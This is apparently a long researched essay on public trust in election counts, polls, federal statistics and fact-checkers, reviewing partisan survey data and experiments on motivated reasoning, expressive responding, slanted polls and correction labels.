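The level of trust that polls find depends heavily on the question. Just before the election, they put Republican trust anywhere from 20 to 77 percent. Two of the pollsters asked about nearly the same thing, the accuracy of the national count, but their results differed by more than 30 points, mainly because one included people who were only "somewhat" confident. Reports in the same week that a fifth of Republicans trust the count and that half do can therefore both be right.

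In every row, trust rose on Trump's side and fell on Harris's, even though largely the same officials were using the same methods in October and December. Any reassurance from a smooth election would not explain why Democrats' confidence fell.

A swing like this can be reasonable. Suppose a Trump supporter thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the counters are honest, regards the election as a toss-up, and believes that dishonest counters would let Trump win only one time in ten. If they announce that he won, she should raise her trust to 83 percent, since dishonest counters would be unlikely to announce that result. If they announce that he lost, she should lower it to 36 percent. But she should also carry her updated trust into the next election, so if she reached 83 percent in 2024, she should drop only to 74 percent after a Republican defeat in 2026. Among actual Republicans, the share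 who trusted the count fell from 82 percent to 52 percent. The comparison is rough, because a share of people is not the same as one person's degree of belief, but it suggests that many Republicans did not carry forward the trust they should have gained in 2024.

Trust also follows the presidency months before an election. *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections' fairness and accuracy?* (Daniller, 2026) compares surveys from four election years, the latest of 3,554 adults in July 2026. In April 2020, with Trump in office, 75 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats expected a fair and accurate election. In August 2022, under Joe Biden, 46 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats did. By July 2026, with Trump back in office, the shares were 55 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats. Kousser and colleagues found a similarly small gap in a survey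 of 11,406 eligible voters that ended in January 2026, in which 65 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats expected an accurate national count.

Partisanship is only part of the explanation for Democrats in 2026, even though the president does not count votes. In a September survey described in KPBS's *UCSD survey finds fewer than half of Americans trust US elections* (2026), 40 percent of respondents thought that immigration agents were likely to appear at polling places in their area, and 60 percent of Democrats said that this would lower their confidence. These people feared federal interference in an election, which is different from resenting the last result. NPR notes that the interference they feared did not happen. Democrats therefore had two reasons to feel better in November, relief and winning, and the surveys cannot separate them.

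The Pulse of NH's *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 76 percent of Democrats, 68 percent of Republicans and 55 percent of independents expected an accurate count. The poll covered 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Seven in 10 Americans Doubt Trump Will Accept Midterm Results* (2026). Van Green's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 7,692 voters a month later, in which 97 percent of people who had voted for Democrats but only 63 percent of those who had voted for Republicans said officials had run the elections well across the country. The gap between the parties was 8 points before the election and 34 points after it, but the questions differ too much to measure the change by subtracting one from the other.

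### How large the winner-loser gap usually is

Political scientists call the difference in trust between the winning and losing sides the winner-loser gap, and some gap is normal. NPR, citing the book *Losers' Consent*, says that in other countries, too, supporters of losing parties usually lose some trust, but it gives no figures for those countries. Kousser told NPR that the swing would ideally be about 10 points in either direction.

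Pew's question about how well officials ran elections nationally makes it possible to compare four American elections:

| Election | Voters for Democrats | Voters for Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94% | 21% | 73 points |
| 2022 | – | – | 43 points, Democrats higher |
| 2024 | 84% | 93% | 9 points |
| 2026 | 97% | 63% | 34 points |

Only 2024 comes close to Kousser's ideal. The 2022 gap shows that winners do not always trust the count, because Republicans took the House of Representatives that year, though by less than they had hoped. In the panel that Good Authority describes, the share of Trump supporters who believed elections were fair rose only from 31 percent to 33 after that election. They seem to have carried their distrust over from 2020 despite this modest success.

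Morning Consult's *Trust in elections increased in 2024, especially among Republicans* (2024) found that trust in elections fell by 32 points among Republicans after they lost in 2020, but by 18 among Democrats after they lost in 2024. One obvious difference is that Harris conceded the next day, while Trump spent four years saying that he had won. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in the KPBS story that, in an experiment, exposure to Trump's tweets reduced confidence in elections only among his supporters. In 2026 Trump accepted the result on election night and began questioning it a few days later, so the 52 percent figure reflects both ordinary disappointment and his influence, and no poll can determine how much of each.

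The panel also gives some reason to doubt that winning fully restores trust. After Trump's 2024 victory, only 11 percent of his supporters strongly agreed that US elections are fair, compared with 37 percent of Harris's supporters, whose candidate had just lost. Most of the Trump supporters who changed their answer moved to "somewhat agree", and a single defeat could easily move them back.

### The count at home and the count elsewhere

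People trust local vote counters more than distant ones. In October 2024, about half of Republicans had high confidence in the count by their local officials, four in ten in their state's count and two in ten in the national count, according to the poll that ABC News reported. After the election, these shares rose to about seven in ten, two-thirds and six in ten, so confidence in the local count rose about half as much as confidence in the national count.

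The gap between trust in local and national election administration was widest after 2020. Among Trump voters, 72 percent were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately, but 21 percent thought that officials had run the election well nationwide. Since a national total is the sum of local ones, these voters mostly distrusted election officials in places where they did not live. The gap persisted in 2026 but was smaller, with 94 percent of voters approving of how officials ran the election in their own community and 83 percent approving of how they ran it across the country.

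Familiarity may explain this, since voters can meet the people who run their polling place. Pew's autumn 2026 survey found a similar pattern for mail and absentee ballots. Among people planning to vote that way, 76 percent trusted the count of those ballots, compared with 47 percent of people planning to vote in person. But people who distrust mail ballots avoid using them, so the gap may not come from experience of voting by mail.

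Many voters may also trust local officials because they live among people of their own party. California is a useful test because Democrats run the state but millions of Republicans live there. The Berkeley IGS Poll (2026) found that California's Democrats were highly confident in the state's ability to run fair elections and feared meddling by the Trump administration, while Republicans had little confidence in the state's officials and seemed to welcome federal oversight. These opposite views cancel out nationally. In Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,591 adults, 72 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans trusted their state or local government to run a fair election, even though, at least in California, the parties disagreed sharply about the same officials.

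Trust in distant counters matters most when a headcount is meant to expose a fabricated consensus. Most members of a supposed national majority are strangers to any one person, so someone who trusts only the count in her own town cannot check whether that majority exists.

### Statisticians, pollsters and fact-checkers

Election officials produce a result that everyone hears about. Most people know much less about the other counters and hold their opinions of them less strongly.

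Recent figures on trust in pollsters by party are hard to find. The nearest substitute is trust in federal statistics, some of which, like the unemployment rate, come from surveys. SSRS (2026), a polling firm, questioned 1,030 adults in March 2026 and found that 53 percent of Republicans, 50 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of independents tended to trust federal statistics. Overall trust had fallen from 53 percent to 47 percent in nine months. Asked whether the agencies that produce the figures are honest and professional, 44 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. Many people therefore seem undecided about these counters, and a manipulator could sway them.

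The similar party figures also obscure a reversal. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, measured trust in federal agencies as sources of information about the government. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least a moderate amount of trust rose from 26 to 49 percent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 percent among Democrats. During that period, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share of all adults with high trust in federal information about jobs and unemployment fell from 25 to 15 percent.

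A 2019 Pew survey, summarized in Political Wire's *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (2019), found that 70 percent of Republicans, 47 percent of independents and 29 percent of Democrats thought fact-checkers tend to favour one side. The survey is old, so it is poor evidence of the exact levels today. Its question also differs from the ones about vote counts, because a person can think a fact-checker picks mostly Republican targets and still believe each ruling. These numbers therefore don't show that Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than they trusted election officials.

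AP-NORC asked adults in one question how much they trusted several sources of election results. Government certifications ranked highest, but only 34 percent trusted them a great deal or quite a bit, compared with 30 percent for national newspapers and television and 17 percent for Trump. Another 33 percent trusted certifications moderately. When the San Diego researchers asked whom people rely on to judge whether an election was accurate, Democrats mostly named election officials, while Republicans mostly named Trump and their friends and family. A certificate from a secretary of state may therefore do little to convince the people who doubt the count most, unless someone they know vouches for it.

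Some of this distrust concerns pressure on the counters more than their honesty. *Election Concerns Run High Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Maese and Jones) reports a Gallup poll in which 67 percent of Americans worried that political leaders would pressure election officials to change outcomes. In the AP-NORC survey, 46 percent were very concerned that the federal government would publicly discredit the results, and 46 percent were very concerned that it would tamper with them. Someone who fears tampering may not believe even an official she considers honest, and praising the official's character will not help.

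In the same survey, 71 percent of respondents said that an explanation of how somebody gathered the information was very important in deciding whether it was factual, while only 21 percent said the same about whether they agreed with it. The swings after each election make it hard to believe that agreement matters so little when people judge vote counts.

### Whether people mean what they tell pollsters

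Some Americans reject even a finished count. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 68 percent of Republicans thought Trump had received more votes than Biden in 2020, and that 38 percent of Democrats thought Harris had received more than Trump in 2024. These answers may be expressive responding by people who know the true figures, but if they are sincere, distrust kept two very large headcounts from convincing many people.

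A photograph of a crowd provides a test because anyone can see how big the crowd is. In January 2017, Trump's press secretary claimed that his inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. There was no official estimate to refute him because the National Park Service had stopped counting crowds. Over the following two days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said*, showed 1,388 adults photographs of the crowds at Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations. They asked half the sample which picture belonged to which president, and 41 percent of Trump voters got it wrong, compared with 8 percent of Clinton voters. Many of those Trump voters may have guessed. They asked the other half only which picture showed more people, and 15 percent of Trump voters chose the visibly smaller crowd, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters and 3 percent of nonvoters.

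Careless clicking would have affected all three groups, so the extra 12 or 13 points among Trump voters are probably expressive. The true share willing to answer this way could be higher, because anyone who did not recognize the photographs had no reason to pick the wrong one. Still, 85 percent of Trump voters did not choose the smaller crowd, even during a public quarrel about it.

Ross and Levy repeated the test with 1,018 people in October 2019. Dolan (2024) reports in *Expressive responding* that Republicans again chose the wrong picture more often than Democrats, and that strong Republicans did so more often than those who only leaned toward the party. The test cannot show whether Democrats would also choose a wrong answer that favored their party, because the correct answer already favors it. Dolan also mentions an earlier study of Trump supporters in Florida, many of whom condemned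 mail voting as open to fraud but kept voting by mail.

Claims about stolen elections seem to be different. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump’s Big Lie*, ran four online surveys with 13,897 responses between November 2020 and September 2021. They tried five ways of getting people to drop a pretence:

- In two of them, they asked respondents to set their feelings aside and answer honestly, in one case adding that researchers sometimes notice when people do not.
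- In another, they gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Some lists included the claim that fraud decided the election. The difference in average totals shows how many people hold that belief without exposing any one of them.
- In the remaining two, they let people express a related feeling separately, in case they were using the fraud question to vent it.

None of these changed Republicans' answers by more than two points, and three of the five estimates went in the wrong direction. That could mean people were already being honest, or that polite requests don't stop them from pretending. Graham and Yair therefore tried offering money. Paying people for the "correct" answer about fraud would have rewarded them for guessing what the researchers believed, so they let people bet on whether Trump would be president on a given date. In November 2020, about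 80 percent of the Republicans who predicted that he would overturn the result appeared to mean it. So did more than 90 percent of those who predicted in July 2021 that evidence of fraud would return him to office.

The bets are the best part of this evidence because they are settled once a set date passes, so nobody has to trust a counter. But they test a prediction, and a person could sincerely believe in the fraud while expecting the courts to ignore it. The respondents were also volunteers from an online labour market, not a random sample. A different method gives a similar answer, though. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from Northwestern's CCPP, describes a study in which Garrett, Bond and Nisbet questioned a panel eight times during and after the 2020 campaign about political falsehoods the researchers had invented. Nobody could have come across these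 claims before, so a partisan who reported having seen the convenient ones was either mistaken or responding expressively. Few people did this. Bias increased as Election Day approached and soon faded afterwards.

The photograph and the election results are less contradictory than they look, because a person can see for herself what the photograph shows but has to trust strangers to count 150 million ballots. Distrust is much more likely to be sincere when nobody can check the count alone, as with nearly every national headcount. But many people who sincerely suspect fraud aren't certain of it. Graham and Yair found that about half of those who said fraud had decided the election were confident of it, while the rest thought it likely but had doubts. The confident ones tended to give the same answer months later. An honest counter has a better chance of persuading those with doubts, though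 only experiments can show whether people who say they distrust a counter really ignore its figures.

People who pretend to distrust a count can do as much damage as those who really distrust it, because neighbours hear only what people say. Suppose the pollster in the waterworks town reports 70 opponents of the sale, and the shopkeeper will speak up only if she thinks at least 70 of the 100 adults accept the report. In fact 80 accept it. But 15 of those 80 are loyal to the company and publicly call the pollster a crook, as do the 20 who really think so. The shopkeeper hears 35 people reject the count, concludes that only 65 accept it, and keeps quiet. If others wait for the same signal, most of the town will still appear to support the sale, even though most people believe the count.

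A campaign to prove that the pollster is honest could persuade at most 20 of the 35, since the other 15 already believe it. Learning what her neighbours privately believe would help the shopkeeper. A list experiment like Graham and Yair's could estimate that, provided she trusted whoever ran it.

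## Experiments on polls: people judge the count by its result

Researchers can test how people judge a poll by showing them the same poll with different results. In almost all such experiments, people find the poll more credible when it shows that most of the public agrees with them. Yet people who think poorly of an unwelcome poll still tend to move toward its figures.

### How much a welcome result helps

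In April 2017, Madson and Hillygus showed 600 online workers an invented Gallup poll on whether immigrants from Muslim countries should have to register with the government (*All the Best Polls Agree with Me*, 2019). Everyone read the same description of the method, and only the result differed. Some people saw 61 percent in favour and 34 percent against, some saw the reverse, and some saw a near tie. They then rated how accurate, trustworthy and informative the poll was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a 13-point scale. People whose side had the majority in the poll rated it two to three points higher than people on the other side. When the poll showed a near tie, the two sides' ratings did not differ significantly.

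Their other study used a national sample of 1,448 people in October 2016. Half saw a poll with Hillary Clinton leading Donald Trump by 51 percent to 42, and half saw one with her leading by a single point. Clinton's supporters rated the poll with the large lead about three steps higher than Trump's supporters did, but the two groups' ratings of the one-point poll again did not differ significantly. The researchers did not include a version with Trump far ahead because they thought nobody would believe it.

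Other teams found the same pattern with other subjects. *Motivated Reasoning in the Perceived Credibility of Public Opinion Polls* (Kuru, Pasek and Traugott, 2017) gave 1,211 American adults reports of polls on gun control and abortion. People who disagreed with the majority found the polls less credible, especially if they knew a lot about politics. *Opinion Polls in Context* (Su and McLeod, 2022) studied polls that politicians quote on Twitter, first with 141 students and a poll on Trump's border wall, then with 459 online workers and a poll on the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare). *Using Experimental Vignettes in Telephone Surveys* (Holbrook, Lavrakas and colleagues, 2025) analyzed three Ohio surveys from 1997 to 2000, with 719, 582 and 797 respondents. Interviewers had described a hypothetical poll on school vouchers, a handgun ban or the state lottery, randomly varying its result and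 methods.

| Experiment | Topic of the poll | Gap in credibility between a welcome and an unwelcome result, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Madson and Hillygus, 2017 sample | Registering immigrants from Muslim countries | 15–23% |
| Madson and Hillygus, 2016 sample | Clinton against Trump | about 23% |
| Su and McLeod, online workers | Affordable Care Act | about 20% |
| Holbrook and colleagues | School vouchers, handguns, lottery | about 4% |

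The Ohio effect is much smaller. Vouchers and the lottery probably aroused less partisan feeling in the late 1990s than Clinton and Trump did in 2016, and Holbrook and colleagues expect a repeat today to find more bias. Still, people in Ohio who agreed with the result were roughly ten points more likely to say elected officials should take the poll into account.

Traugott (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Poll Results Don't Necessarily Depend on Data Quality*, reports that researchers have also found the bias in Mexico and England. Most of the experiments were part of surveys full of political questions, and Traugott thinks the bias may be weaker in other settings. Traugott describes a stronger effect among conservatives, but Su and McLeod found that a welcome result raised ratings by 1.55 points on a seven-point scale among Democrats and by only 0.62 among Republicans.

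### What good methods and a famous name can do

Higher poll quality mostly did not overcome the bias in Ohio. Holbrook and colleagues combined the poll's sample size, participation rate, sampling method, sponsor and polling organization into one index of quality. Across all respondents, this index had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the poll was.

Quality did matter to university graduates who disagreed with the result and heard it before the methods. Among them, rated accuracy was a third of the scale higher for the best poll on the index than for the worst. Holbrook and colleagues explain that an unwelcome result gives people a reason to examine the methods, and education gives them the ability to. Quality made no clear difference to the accuracy ratings of graduates who heard the methods first, before they knew that they would dislike the result.

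The researchers had predicted this pattern from psychological theory, which makes it more believable, but the group had only 133 people. One finding also fits poorly. On whether officials should consider the poll, its quality also mattered to graduates who liked the result and had heard the methods first. If the explanation is right, a pollster trying to expose a false majority should announce the result first and explain the methods straight afterwards, though this would mainly help with educated opponents.

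People may judge a poll's quality better when they can compare it with other polls. *When polls disagree* (2020), by Kuru, Pasek and Traugott, describes an experiment with a national sample before the 2016 election. People again preferred polls that showed their candidate ahead, but the bias shrank when the polls visibly differed in quality. More educated people were better at identifying the good poll. Less educated people were less biased when they saw polls of varying quality.

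Explaining a survey's methods can also reduce trust in it. Holbrook and colleagues describe a national American experiment by Johnson, Silber and Darling in which people trusted a survey less after hearing several details about its methods, perhaps because the details drew attention to its limits. But in a German experiment, people trusted a survey more when told it had a large or representative sample. Briefly describing a survey's strengths may therefore build more trust than full disclosure, although the pollster would be less open with the public.

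Naming a well-known pollster did not always make a poll more credible. Among Su and McLeod's student participants, attributing the poll to Gallup raised its rating by nearly a point on a seven-point scale. In their larger study, naming the pollster did not raise ratings overall in either party. Putting the same figures in a tweet by Trump or Joe Biden lowered their credibility by 0.62 points on average and made people rely more on whether they liked the result. Naming the pollster reduced that extra bias, most clearly among Republicans.

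An honest pollster may thus lose credibility when friendly politicians repeat the result. The news outlet seems to matter less. In a 2017 experiment, Kuru, Pasek and Traugott found that people judged a poll much the same whether Fox News or MSNBC reported it.

### Motivated reasoning or reasonable doubt

Most of these researchers attribute the bias to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. But people also tend to think that most others agree with them, which gives them a good reason to doubt a poll that shows otherwise. The newcomer in the waterworks town similarly had reason to doubt the pollster who called the crowd fake.

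Suppose a good poll is right nine times out of ten about whether Clinton has a large lead, while a bad one is no better than a coin toss. Everyone thinks a poll is equally likely to be good or bad. A Clinton supporter thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she has a large lead, and a Trump supporter thinks there is a 40 percent chance. A poll then shows a large lead. The Clinton supporter should now be 60 percent sure the poll is good, and the Trump supporter 46 percent sure. They differ by 14 points, although neither let a preference affect their judgment.

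Madson and Hillygus argue that their design rules out this explanation, because people with the same opinion rated the poll differently depending on its result. But the two supporters in the example would do that too, since each would trust the poll more if it came out as he or she expected. The experiment recorded which side people were on, but not how many others they thought agreed with them.

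Madson and Hillygus also found that supporters of both candidates became about half a point more enthusiastic, on a nine-point scale, after seeing Clinton's large lead. This need not be irrational in Trump's supporters, because enthusiasm may not measure what they believe about the race. Someone can accept that her candidate is losing and rally to him for that reason.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to control what people expect independently of what they want. Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller (2022), in *Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns*, came closest by giving everyone the same background information and measuring their beliefs after each new poll. They describe a person's learning as

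new estimate = old estimate + δ × (poll result − old estimate),

where δ is the share of the distance to the poll that she moves. Two things determine δ. One is how precise she thinks the poll is, which the researchers express as the fraction ρ of its sample that she treats as real information. The other is d, the weight that she carries over from her earlier beliefs. A biased person could therefore resist an unwelcome poll by distrusting it (a low ρ) or by clinging to what she thought before (a high d).

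In their first experiment, 1,388 online workers followed a race between two parties without real names. They saw 100 results from similar districts, averaging either 50 or 67 percent for party A, and then three polls of 1,000 people each. The workers moved about three-quarters of the way toward each new poll, treating each sample of 1,000 as if it contained only about 110 people. Stoetzer and colleagues note that real election polls are imprecise enough to warrant a similarly heavy discount, because they have sources of error besides sampling.

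The second experiment, in the autumn of 2020, tested 2,000 online workers who were Democrats or Republicans. Everyone first saw the same history of a closely divided district. They then saw three polls, from either Fox News or MSNBC, in which one party's candidate had 51, then 54, then 58 percent. With Fox News polls, Democrats gave their earlier beliefs less weight when the Democrat was ahead (0.25) than when the Republican was (0.63). They also thought favourable polls were more precise, but this mattered less. Republicans did not show a comparable difference.

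This is fairly good evidence of motivated reasoning among Democrats, since all participants had the same history to go on. But Biden was gaining support at the time, which may have given Democrats other grounds for expecting him to do well. A cleaner test would pay a randomly chosen half of the participants if party A wins and the other half if party B wins, so that chance decides who wants which result. Little (2021), whom Stoetzer and colleagues cite, holds that motives and different starting beliefs are "observationally equivalent", so ordinary data on how people react to polls will not distinguish between them.

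People on both sides moved toward the polls, which is the more important finding for an honest counter. Democrats and Republicans both started out expecting the Democrat to get close to 50 percent. After three Fox News polls in which the candidate rose to 58 percent, Democrats expected 57 percent and Republicans 54. This is evidence against the strong claim that a count has no effect on people inclined to doubt it. Democrats also responded more to a Democratic lead when Fox News reported it than when MSNBC did, which makes sense if they expected Fox News to favour Republicans.

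The model also implies that a general distrust of polls matters less over time. After many polls of the same size, δ settles at 1 − d for any ρ above zero. Someone who thinks little of every poll also has little confidence in her old estimate, because it came from earlier polls, so the newest one still moves her, though she remains less certain. This applies only if she distrusts polls because she thinks they are imprecise. If she suspects the pollster of lying, trust limits the effect as in the likelihood-ratio formula, and more reports from the same pollster will not help much.

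### Telling people what others think

A headcount that exposes a fabricated consensus has to correct a belief that people already hold about one another. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, Markant, Sah and colleagues (2025) asked 239 Democrats and 244 Republicans to guess, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly the other party supported political violence and undemocratic practices. On violence, Democrats guessed about 40 points too high and Republicans about 25. Most participants then saw charts of the other party's actual answers to an earlier survey.

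The further off people's guesses had been, the less they trusted the data. This fits both explanations, since someone whose guess was very wrong finds the truth more surprising and may also be more invested in thinking badly of the other party. Of 464 written comments, 116 showed resistance to the correction and 83 showed a better opinion of the other side. Sixteen participants thought the people in the survey had lied. One Democrat suspected that the conservatives they feared were not taking such surveys.

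These objections have little to do with the counter's honesty. A participant may think the researchers reported every answer faithfully and still believe that Republicans hide their real views from researchers. A more trusted pollster would not convince this person, but a list experiment like Graham and Yair's might, if the person understood how it worked.

The charts still had some effect. One version showed the average and a dot for every respondent. People who saw it themselves expressed less support for violence (by about 4 points) and undemocratic practices (by about 6 points) than people who saw no data. Only the second difference was significant in a conventional statistical test. Participants could also recall afterwards that the data showed the other party to be less extreme than they had guessed, but this doesn't show that they believed the data.

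A manipulator may not need to attack the pollster to undo such a correction. Markant and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by the political scientist James Druckman in which a similar correction lost its effect once people read about the uncertainty of survey data or about conflicting evidence. All polls are uncertain, so anyone could truthfully cite that uncertainty against an honest count. In other experiments they cite, people accepted the correction about the other party but did not change their own support for undemocratic practices, so greater trust in the count would have done little to reduce that support.

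Students at American universities have openly disbelieved posters saying that most of their classmates drink moderately. The posters are meant for students who drink heavily because they think everyone does. Polonec, Major and Atwood (2006) asked 277 students about the message that most students have no more than four drinks at a party, and 73 percent did not believe it. But 53 percent of the 277 said they drank five or more at a sitting. The published norm contradicted what many of them saw every weekend, and it may have been wrong about the people they knew.

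A count is easier to believe when it covers people in the same room. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) gathered 500 married men in Riyadh in sessions with other men from nearby. Most privately supported women's right to work outside the home, but most also underestimated how many of the others did. The researchers told half of the men how many in their own session supported it. Of those told, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Some months later, the wives of the men who were told were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

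These men still had to trust the researchers to add up the answers honestly. But they had answered the same question themselves and could see who else was counted, so they had to trust the researchers less than a student reading a poster would. The experiment did not include men who heard the same figure from a distant pollster, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from taking part in the poll and seeing who else did.

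### Slanted polls that voters know are slanted

If suspicion weakens honest counts, it should weaken false ones too. Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues tested this in *Can biased polls distort electoral results?* (2023) with 375 students at British universities. In each session, 15 voters chose between candidates J and K in 15 elections, earning more money if the candidate who was better for them won. Seven voters knew how good each candidate was, while the other eight had to work it out from polls.

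Before every election, the researchers ran five small polls of four voters each. In the slanted sessions, they published only the two best for K. All the polls were genuine, so the distortion came entirely from choosing which ones to show.

| What voters knew about the slant | What voters saw in the comparison sessions | K's gain in vote share from the slant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five polls | 16 points |
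| Nothing | Two polls chosen at random | 8.6 points |
| The exact selection rule | All five polls | 6.1 points |

Even voters who knew exactly how the researchers had chosen the polls did not discount them enough. K averaged 74.5 percent in the published polls. These voters expected K to get 68.7 percent, and K got about 65.5. K won 64 percent of the elections, compared with 57 percent when voters saw all the polls, but that difference could be due to chance.

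The experiments are too small to establish that the warning cut the effect from 16 points to 6. The slanted sessions in the first two experiments followed identical rules, yet K got 75 percent of the vote in one and 69 percent in the other. The warning may have helped a lot or only a little, but it clearly did not make the slanted polls harmless.

A false count can therefore sway people who don't fully trust it, much as the unwelcome polls in Stoetzer and colleagues' experiment moved partisans part of the way. No experiment here compares an honest and a false count that people distrust equally, so it is unclear which loses more influence when people are suspicious. The laboratory voters also had the advantage of knowing the selection rule for certain, whereas real voters usually have to guess whether a pollster is hiding unfavourable results, and how many.

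Some voters who switched to K had not been deceived about the candidates. In the first experiment, the voters who knew the candidates' quality could easily work out which one would earn them more. Yet in 20 percent of their decisions they voted for K when J would have paid them better, compared with 9 percent in the sessions without slanted polls. Boukouras and colleagues suggest that these voters liked voting for the likely winner, much like the contractor in the waterworks town. In the third experiment, where everyone knew about the slant, the figure was 9 percent both with and without slanted polls. Exposing the slant to everyone may have removed the attraction of joining the apparent winner, even though voters still overestimated K's support.

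## Experiments on corrections from fact-checkers and election officials

People who distrust fact-checkers still find false posts less believable when fact-checkers label them false. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that a count from a distrusted counter has no effect. Election officials have also raised confidence in the vote count among people who doubted it. But most of these results come from surveys, in which people have to look at the correction. A campaign that sent similar messages to sceptical voters around Houston had almost no effect.

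### Labels from fact-checkers whom people distrust

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) describes 21 experiments that Cameron Martel and David Rand ran with 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false. A randomly chosen group saw warning labels on most of the false ones, and the rest saw none. In ten experiments people rated the headlines' accuracy, and in eleven they said how likely they were to share them.

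Martel and Rand measured trust with eight questions, such as how often people thought they could trust professional fact-checkers to check the news fairly. In a first test on 1,000 people, the answers were consistent with one another and predicted who would choose to see warning labels in a later task. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, whether the fact-checking organization leaned left or right, according to MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024). Republicans who knew more about how journalists produce news trusted them even less.

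Reynolds (2024), in *Fact checks work*, separates the results for the least trusting quarter of participants from those for people with a trust score of zero:

| Reduction, compared with people who saw no labels | All participants | Least trusting quarter | Trust score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | 27.6% | about 20% | 12.9% |
| Willingness to share them | 24.6% | – | 16.7% |

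Even at zero trust, the labels reduced belief by almost half as much as they did on average. This contradicts the strong claim and supports the weak one, that less trust means less effect. Each extra point on the trust scale made the labels 22 percent more effective at reducing belief. Trust made less difference to the labels' effect on sharing, and in an earlier analysis, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, Martel found no evidence that it made any. But nobody assigned trust at random, and people who distrust fact-checkers differ from other people in many ways, so raising their trust might not make them respond like everyone else.

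Under the likelihood-ratio formula, someone with no trust in a counter should ignore it. Martel and Rand suggest five reasons why people who reported no trust in fact-checkers still responded to them. Three imply that these people had more trust than their answers showed. They might doubt fact-checkers in general but accept a particular verdict, or respect fact-checkers' skill but object to their choice of targets. Some Republicans might also have reported distrust to express their partisanship rather than their actual view.

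The remaining two explanations don't require people to trust the source of the label. A label may prompt people to look harder at a headline and notice that it is implausible. People may also worry that endorsing a labelled post will make them look foolish. If the labels worked mainly as prompts, we can learn little about headcounts from the result, because the newcomer in the waterworks town can't work out how many of her neighbours oppose the sale by looking harder at the forum. Researchers could measure the prompting effect by adding labels that participants know come from an uninformative source, such as a coin toss.

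### Does it matter who attaches the label?

Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, varied whether warning labels on false posts named the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool as their source. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each judged eight posts, half of them false. All four labels reduced trust in the false posts, by between 0.11 and 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the differences between them were too small to be reliable. Labels naming other users did not clearly reduce people's willingness to share the posts, but few people wanted to share them anyway.

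Larger differences appeared among people who distrusted news organizations. For them, the AI label reduced trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for labels from fact-checkers and 0.20 for labels from other users. The platform's label had no detectable effect on this group or on people who distrusted social media platforms. The second result is the closest any of these experiments comes to supporting the strong claim, but it was not far from statistical significance, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

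Some participants seem to have regarded AI as neutral. One wrote, "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media". This was a few months after ChatGPT became popular, so opinions may have changed as people have seen more of AI's mistakes.

A fact-checker with a known political leaning can also be effective. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, showed 216 Americans false headlines with warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker" or a "Red Fact-Checker". Both warnings reduced belief in the headlines, including among people on the other side. Conservatives responded especially well when the liberal fact-checker rejected a false story that favoured liberals, as the formula predicts for a verdict against the counter's own side. Liberals did not show the equivalent pattern, though, and the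 sample was small.

The explanation in a correction may matter as much as who issues it. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, people rated unexplained flags from experts as slightly less trustworthy than user-written notes that explained the error.

### Persuading people that their side lost

Election experiments come closer to the problem of a headcount because they test whether people will accept a count that went against them. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to persuade people to accept the result. One was to show them allies of the losing candidate who vouched for it. The other was prebunking, which means giving people accurate information before they meet a false claim. Here, the information covered how officials protect mail ballots, test voting machines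 and keep voter lists up to date.

In the United States, 3,772 people took part shortly before the 2022 midterms. The allies were Republican officials and judges who had rejected Donald Trump's claims about the 2020 election, and the explanations came from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. In Brazil, 2,949 people took part in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, had stormed Congress. The allies included Bolsonaro's son, and the explanations came from the Superior Electoral Court, which runs the country's elections. In both countries, a third group read articles on unrelated subjects.

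| Who answered, and what they accepted | Unrelated articles | Loser's allies vouch for the result | Officials explain the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans: Biden was the rightful winner | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Republicans: Biden was the rightful winner | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| All Brazilians: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| The third who liked Bolsonaro most: confident in the 2022 election | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

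In Brazil, the institution responsible for the voting machines persuaded some of Bolsonaro's supporters, even though he had repeatedly told them the machines were insecure. But after the corrections, more than half of Republicans still did not accept Biden's victory, and more than 70 percent of Bolsonaro's warmest supporters lacked confidence in the election.

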